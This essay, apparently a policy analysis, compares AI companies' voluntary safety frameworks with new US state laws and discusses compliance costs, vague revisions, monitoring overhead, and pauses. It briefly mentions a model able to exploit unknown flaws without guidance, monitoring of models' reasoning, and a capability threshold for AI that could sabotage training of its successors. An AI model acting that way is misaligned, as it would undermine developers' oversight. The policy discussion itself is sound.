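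OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, its highest cybersecurity threshold. This meant that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That classification required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

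OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the same time. A company has good reason to update its rules after a serious incident, but a model approaching the top threshold also gives it a reason to weaken them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. No frontier law requires a company to keep such a team unless its framework promises one.

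*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security work could catch up. Anthropic had deleted its implied promise to pause nine months earlier. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging a power to stop by whether anyone has used or tested it. By that standard, the November pause is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the deleted promise was.

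But the pause covers only release, and Amodei still considers a halt to development neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic can end the pause at any time, and its rivals can keep releasing models in the meantime. The record suggests that companies will make real sacrifices for safety for a while, particularly after a frightening incident. It gives much less reason to expect that all of them will, or that they'll continue when a rival gains customers by doing less.

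### Can outsiders tell whether companies keep their word?

A broken promise can hurt a company's reputation only if someone notices, which is difficult when the promise is vague. Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their 480 judgments, partly because the White House commitments were loosely worded. For example, one promise was to "empower" trust and safety teams, which could mean many different things.

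Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies and found that every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and seven didn't mention internal audits. The researchers concluded that the frameworks were better suited to helping companies improve their own practices than to holding them accountable.

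Even careful graders reach different conclusions. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. AI Lab Watch also considered research and other conduct, so the two sets of scores measure different things, but a customer trying to reward the safer company would still have trouble knowing which set to use.

Revisions make the task harder. Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own explanation of a revision would learn what had changed. For 64% of material changes, the explanation failed to identify the specific change and its direction. This failure rate was 70% for weakened commitments and 52% for strengthened ones. For 30% of material changes, the explanation did not mention even the general subject.

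An earlier version of Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research referred to speeding up progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The next version removed the number and the dates, although the announcement said Google had "sharpened" its thresholds.

A determined reader can still find such changes by comparing the old and new texts, as Zhu did. Anthropic makes this easier for most revisions by publishing a copy with every edit marked, but it didn't do so for its large 2026 rewrite. The texts also show only what a company promises. Checking what it does requires access to its records and staff. METR has had such access at Anthropic, but a company that grants access voluntarily can later refuse it.

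### Do the laws add cost without adding safety?

Estimates of compliance costs are scarce and rough. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used several AI models to estimate the hours a company would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act, which was then stricter than it is now. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $300 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $843,000, or less than 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. That figure excludes the cost of the Illinois audit and any lawsuits.

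Safeguards can cost far more than paperwork. If OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead applied to a $140 million training run, it would add $28 million, about 33 times Rinehart's highest figure. The state laws don't require that monitoring or any other particular safeguard, so their direct costs are low. But critics can fairly ask how much safety such cheap duties can produce.

Rigidity is a more serious concern in principle, but in practice these laws leave nearly all the substance to the companies, which can revise their frameworks without permission. The rigid parts are the definitions, especially the threshold of 10^26 operations. So far they have mostly let companies avoid duties, as with the many Claude models below the threshold. This is a reason to let an agency update the threshold, but it does little to support having no law.

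Evidence that the laws have changed behavior is mixed. Several companies wrote new or fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, so the laws probably produced more documents. But Zhu found no sign that the laws made revisions clearer. Under the stricter test, companies failed to identify 60% of changes in revisions completed before California's law took effect and 67% in those completed afterward. The comparison covers only three pairs of versions before that date and five after, which is too few to show that the law made disclosure of changes worse.

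xAI is the most striking case. Zhu found no explanation of any kind for its June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes, 24 of them weakening or removing a commitment or moving it elsewhere. California already required a large developer to publish a justification for a material change. Unless xAI published one somewhere that Zhu missed, the duty seems to have had little effect in this case.

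Anthropic's compliance framework shows the law working somewhat better. In it, Anthropic promises to justify each material update, closely following California's wording, and includes an itemized list of changes, which the law doesn't require. But Anthropic withdrew the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, so readers can't check the list against them.

Nobody has shown that the laws have prevented an accident, but the first took effect less than a year ago, too recently to reasonably expect such evidence. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory approaches work better. The claim that statutes add no safety is therefore unproven. The laws do let an attorney general act when a company breaks a commitment it has made. If the commitment is only voluntary, the attorney general can act only if breaking it also violates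 some other law.

### Could companies drop their promises now that there are laws?

Voluntary commitments can't replace laws, but they are still necessary because some of the most useful ones go well beyond what any state requires.

The Seoul promise to hold back a model with intolerable risks has no counterpart in the state laws. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that could sabotage the training of its successors, and another for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. The laws don't list faster research as a danger. The White House commitments covered research on bias and rewards for reporting security flaws, which the three frontier laws also leave out.

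The laws may end some of these promises. The White House signatories promised to continue only until regulations covered the same issues, so a company could point to California's act and declare the overlapping commitments finished. The act requires much less on some of those issues. For example, a developer must describe how it uses outside testers, but it doesn't have to use any.

Voluntary commitments can also cover developers that the laws don't reach. G42 is probably outside all three state laws, but it promises in its framework to have external auditors check each year whether it follows the framework, much as Illinois requires. Chinese laboratories with no American customers could make the same promise, but few have. Alibaba and DeepSeek hadn't signed the Seoul commitments or published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment.

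A company can also act much faster than a legislature. Four weeks after the Hugging Face break-in became public in July, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new work on securing the company's research systems and monitoring its models' written reasoning. The ASSURE Act, California's main legislative response, didn't appear until December. A statute that specified the right monitoring method in July might have been out of date by then.

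But a company can weaken a safeguard as quickly as it can add one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could object or demand a justification. California now requires companies to justify changes to a legally required framework, but still gives nobody the power to object. Statutes are slow to improve, but they are also slow to weaken, which is an advantage when a company is under pressure to release a product quickly.

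### Should the law enforce what companies write?

The most common compromise is for companies to write the rules and for the law to check and enforce them, as in California's "trust but verify" approach. Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach because legislators who act too early may lock in bad policies, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. A law that makes companies disclose what they do can produce the evidence for better rules later. They add that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

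Rosenbacke and colleagues propose moving from voluntary commitments to law in stages, using the commitments to test future laws. A company would first publish who can stop a release and how often anyone has done so. A contract would then give an outside body the power to stop releases, and a law would eventually make the arrangement permanent. They examined 50 older safeguards, including football referees and halts in stock trading, and found that almost all began as a single rule adopted by one party. Banking supervision also began as an agreement among those being supervised, before statutes made it binding.

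Much of the industry now accepts some form of binding requirement. Amodei's proposed legislation would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of AI development, especially where AI builds better AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. These companies have an interest in rules that also bind their rivals, but that doesn't make the rules a bad idea.

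Zhu proposes a small, inexpensive improvement to the existing laws. Besides explaining why it revised its framework, a company would have to list each material change and say whether it strengthened or weakened a commitment. A marked-up copy would satisfy the requirement. This would make it much harder for a company to remove a number from a commitment and describe the result as sharper. It would also help an auditor who might otherwise read only the latest version and never learn what the company had promised before.

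None of this addresses the main objection, that the companies still set the standard. If the median framework deserves a score of 18%, even perfect enforcement would only make companies comply with a weak document. Even Anthropic suggests in its 2026 policy that third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

Defenders of the compromise reply that legislators don't know where to set the standard, which is true of some subjects but not others. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing promise on every criterion. On governance, such as who owns a risk and who can challenge a decision, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. On analyzing risks and setting limits, it would score only 39%, because nobody has a very good method yet.

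Legislators could therefore write firmer rules on governance now. They could require developers to name a risk officer, conduct an internal audit, and protect staff who object, and they could ban developers from suppressing outside evaluators' findings. Banks and nuclear plants have used similar arrangements for decades, and most of these requirements resemble something at least one AI developer has already promised. Some of those promises may be easier to write than to carry out, particularly for companies whose models aren't dangerous yet, so legislators would need to check how they work in practice.

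Thresholds for dangerous capabilities are harder to put into law. Anthropic wrote its own thresholds and knew its models better than any legislator could, but it still couldn't tell whether some of those models had crossed them. A threshold set by statute would be just as hard to apply and harder to correct. For now, it makes more sense to let companies choose these thresholds, as long as they have to publish them, explain the evidence behind them and let someone independent examine the results.
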